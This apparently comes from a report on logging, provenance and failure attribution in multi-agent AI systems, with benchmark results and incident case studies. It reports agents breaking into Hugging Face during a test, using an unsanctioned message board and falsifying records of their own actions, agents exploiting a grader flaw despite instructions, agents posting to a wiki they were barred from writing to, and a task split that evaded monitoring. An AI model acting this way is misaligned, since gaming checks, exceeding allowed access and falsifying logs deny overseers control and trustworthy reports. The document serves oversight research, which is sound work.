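### Trace formats and provenance

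OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records a run as a trace, which is divided into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model, and has a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the agent, the model and the tool, so that monitoring products from different companies can read the same trace. The conventions make it optional to record the full text of the model's input and output, which can be long and private, so a trace can follow the standard and still omit what an agent read.

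Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and which version it was based on. The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for provenance, in 2013. PROV links entities, such as one version of a file, to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or programs responsible. In the f_A example, it would record that A's edit used version 7 of utils.py and generated version 4 of main.py. Anyone who later found a mistake in version 7 could follow such links to everything based on it.

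*TRACE* (2026) includes an example from an accounts department. An agent's instruction file gives special treatment to invoices under $50,000, but the limit in the company's policy is $25,000. Asked to pay an invoice for $45,000, the agent sends it through the ordinary payment route instead of to the procurement department, then ignores two later signs that the purchase needs approval. The record of this fault identifies the instruction file, the section and the policy document with the correct figure, all of which the researchers knew in advance because they had planted the fault. To trace a real fault to its source in the same way, a developer would need a log of which version of the instructions the agent had read.

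Provenance can also disappear when agents store facts in a shared memory. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call it provenance collapse when an agent retrieves a fact but can't find out who wrote it, when, or from what source. They tested a live memory service called MemClaw by writing 50 chains of four entries, each with a link to the entry before it. Following the links back from the last entry recovered every chain, with the right author at each step. Earlier runs had lost some chains because the service rejects writes beyond ten a second. The test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service preserves provenance, not that agents would record it correctly.

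MemClaw's handling of outdated entries was less reliable. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of conflicting facts to it, such as two different regions for the same service. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both facts, it marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But its duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the check for contradictions could run. An update that changes one word looks much like a duplicate, and rejecting it leaves the old fact in place. The researchers could not tell how often this happened, because their test data was also repetitive. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, and the team tested no other service.

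*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from mistakes in it.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The simplest method gives the model the whole log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on runs of a hand-built team, this method found the right agent 48 percent of the time but the right step only 5 percent. A newer method, SDBL, found the right agent 69 percent of the time and the right step 28 percent. On runs of automatically generated teams, SDBL raised the step score from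 16 to 40 percent.

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of a failure from such logs in at least 21 percent of Who&When's 184 cases. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs, recording the full input to every step, the output, the tool activity, and a description of the system and its agents. They then removed parts of this record to see how much worse an AI investigator became at finding the cause.

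| What the investigator could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The missing information mattered most for finding the step that caused the failure. When the investigator could rerun the system from a suspected step and test whether a change there would have prevented the failure, the score for finding that step rose from 30 to 33 percent.

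People also disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. Before Chen and colleagues' experts discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to that agent. In the f_A example, if a testing agent was supposed to run the combined program and didn't, the failure would count against the tester, even though A's stale read came first. A low score can therefore mean that the investigator applied a different rule about blame.

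### Which fields matter

A longer log is not always better. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated faults that resemble a stale read. Early in a workflow, a component selects a reference that is valid but wrong or outdated for the task. Nothing visibly goes wrong until a later step uses the reference and updates the wrong record. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the step that introduced the wrong reference.

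| What the log contained | Correct step, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Everything except the chosen reference | 0% |
| Everything except what the references pointed to | 9–66% |
| Everything except tool inputs and state changes | 81–100% |
| Only tool activity, final checks and error status | 0% |

Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and state changes. Zhu and Pu suggest that details of later effects can draw a model towards a later step.

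The result of zero without the chosen reference is partly due to the test's design. The faults came in pairs with different origins, and removing the reference made the two logs in each pair identical, so any method that gave identical logs the same answer could be right at most half the time. The models did worse because they nearly always picked the step where the wrong reference took effect.

A sparse log can show that something failed without showing where the failure began. With a reduced set of fields based on OpenTelemetry, the models detected failures almost perfectly but found the origin at most 0.5 percent of the time. Zhu and Pu chose these fields themselves, and a real OpenTelemetry trace can hold more, so the result applies to sparse traces rather than to OpenTelemetry in general.

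When a log fits two causes equally well, the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu told models to say so, but Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause 12.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not change it for DeepSeek or Qwen.

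The decisive step is much harder to find in real failures than in generated ones. On 218 traces from TraceElephant, the same five models found it only 10 to 24 percent of the time with the fullest log they received, although Zhu and Pu had cut long inputs to 3,000 characters.

The same caution applies to the largest benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them. But a planted error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one set of runs, choosing the last step that contained written reasoning located the error 99.7 percent of the time, so a model could score well there without understanding the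 failure.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators could recover from the logs. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

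The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow an idea from one agent's request to another's action. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

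The logs also showed that many of the agents believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had obtained in an unintended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Much of the group's effort therefore went into getting past a check that did not exist, and this would be hard to understand from the agents' actions alone.

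Some of the evidence was missing or unreliable. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. A log is much stronger evidence if the agents it describes cannot change it, but in about 7 percent of these transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

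METR does not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It could not run experiments on the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI also limited the investigation to a set period and seven questions, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how the behaviour arose in training.

Most transcripts were also very long, many of them millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception.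 The human investigators made mistakes too. They at first mistook part of an agent's name for a phase of the project, and learned otherwise only on their third visit.

### Reading the logs together

In the f_A example, A's record shows an agent that read a file, wrote its code and saved it, and B's record looks equally normal. The fault appears only when somebody compares the two. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar problem in a case of deliberate misuse. A hacking group split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents, and monitoring that examined each task separately missed the plan.

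Agents, like people, can compare records if they have access to them. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the software added every proof that passed an automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating. After about an hour, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

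The cheating spread through the library, because agents that opened it to study good proofs found fraudulent ones and copied the method. About 9 percent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 percent at first refused but later cheated. One of them concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because it could see that others had cheated without punishment.

The same channels carried objections. About 24 percent of the agents refused to cheat and protested in some way. One examined the library, worked out what had happened and told three others. Another posted a public warning and reported the flaw. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers argue that cutting off communication would have removed this scrutiny without preventing the cheating. They recommend giving agents open channels that people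 and other agents can audit.

Agents also need a reason to use the official channels. Clark reports that other OpenAI agents, which were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, left 18,000 posts for each other on an obscure German wiki. Agents might be less likely to improvise channels like this if an official one were convenient, and its operator could log its messages from the start.

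The DeepMind study supports only part of this argument. Seeing the proofs helped some agents discover the fraud, but it also taught others to cheat. The study had no comparison group without a shared library, so it is unclear which effect was larger. The protests did not stop the cheating. Agents could not remove a false proof, and nobody was reading the complaints they sent to the organisers.

### What a log leaves out

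A model's written reasoning may omit what caused its decision. An agent might say it chose a function for its speed, when it would have chosen whichever function came first in the file. Rerunning the step with the functions in a different order would test this in a way that rereading the explanation would not.

Conventions are hard to find in a log because agents that rely on one may never mention it. A's belief that nobody renames shared functions appears nowhere in the f_A log. A developer can see that A did not reread the file, but cannot tell whether A relied on the convention or never considered the risk.

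When sellers in Anthropic's pricing game match prices without private messages, a log of prices alone would not show whether a seller had read its rivals' prices before setting its own, but a log of inputs would. To test whether those prices influenced the decision, researchers could give the seller the same history with one rival's price changed.

A complete log also does not help an agent that never reads it. In the DeepMind study, 62 percent of the agents never noticed the cheating and kept working until no problems were left, although the false proofs were in a library open to all of them. Software can partly make up for this by acting on the log itself, as S-Bus does when it rejects an edit based on an old version.

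### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

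The Act doesn't specify most of what these logs must contain. It does require systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to log the database searched and the input that produced a match. It has no similar rule about which version of a file an agent read, and an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.
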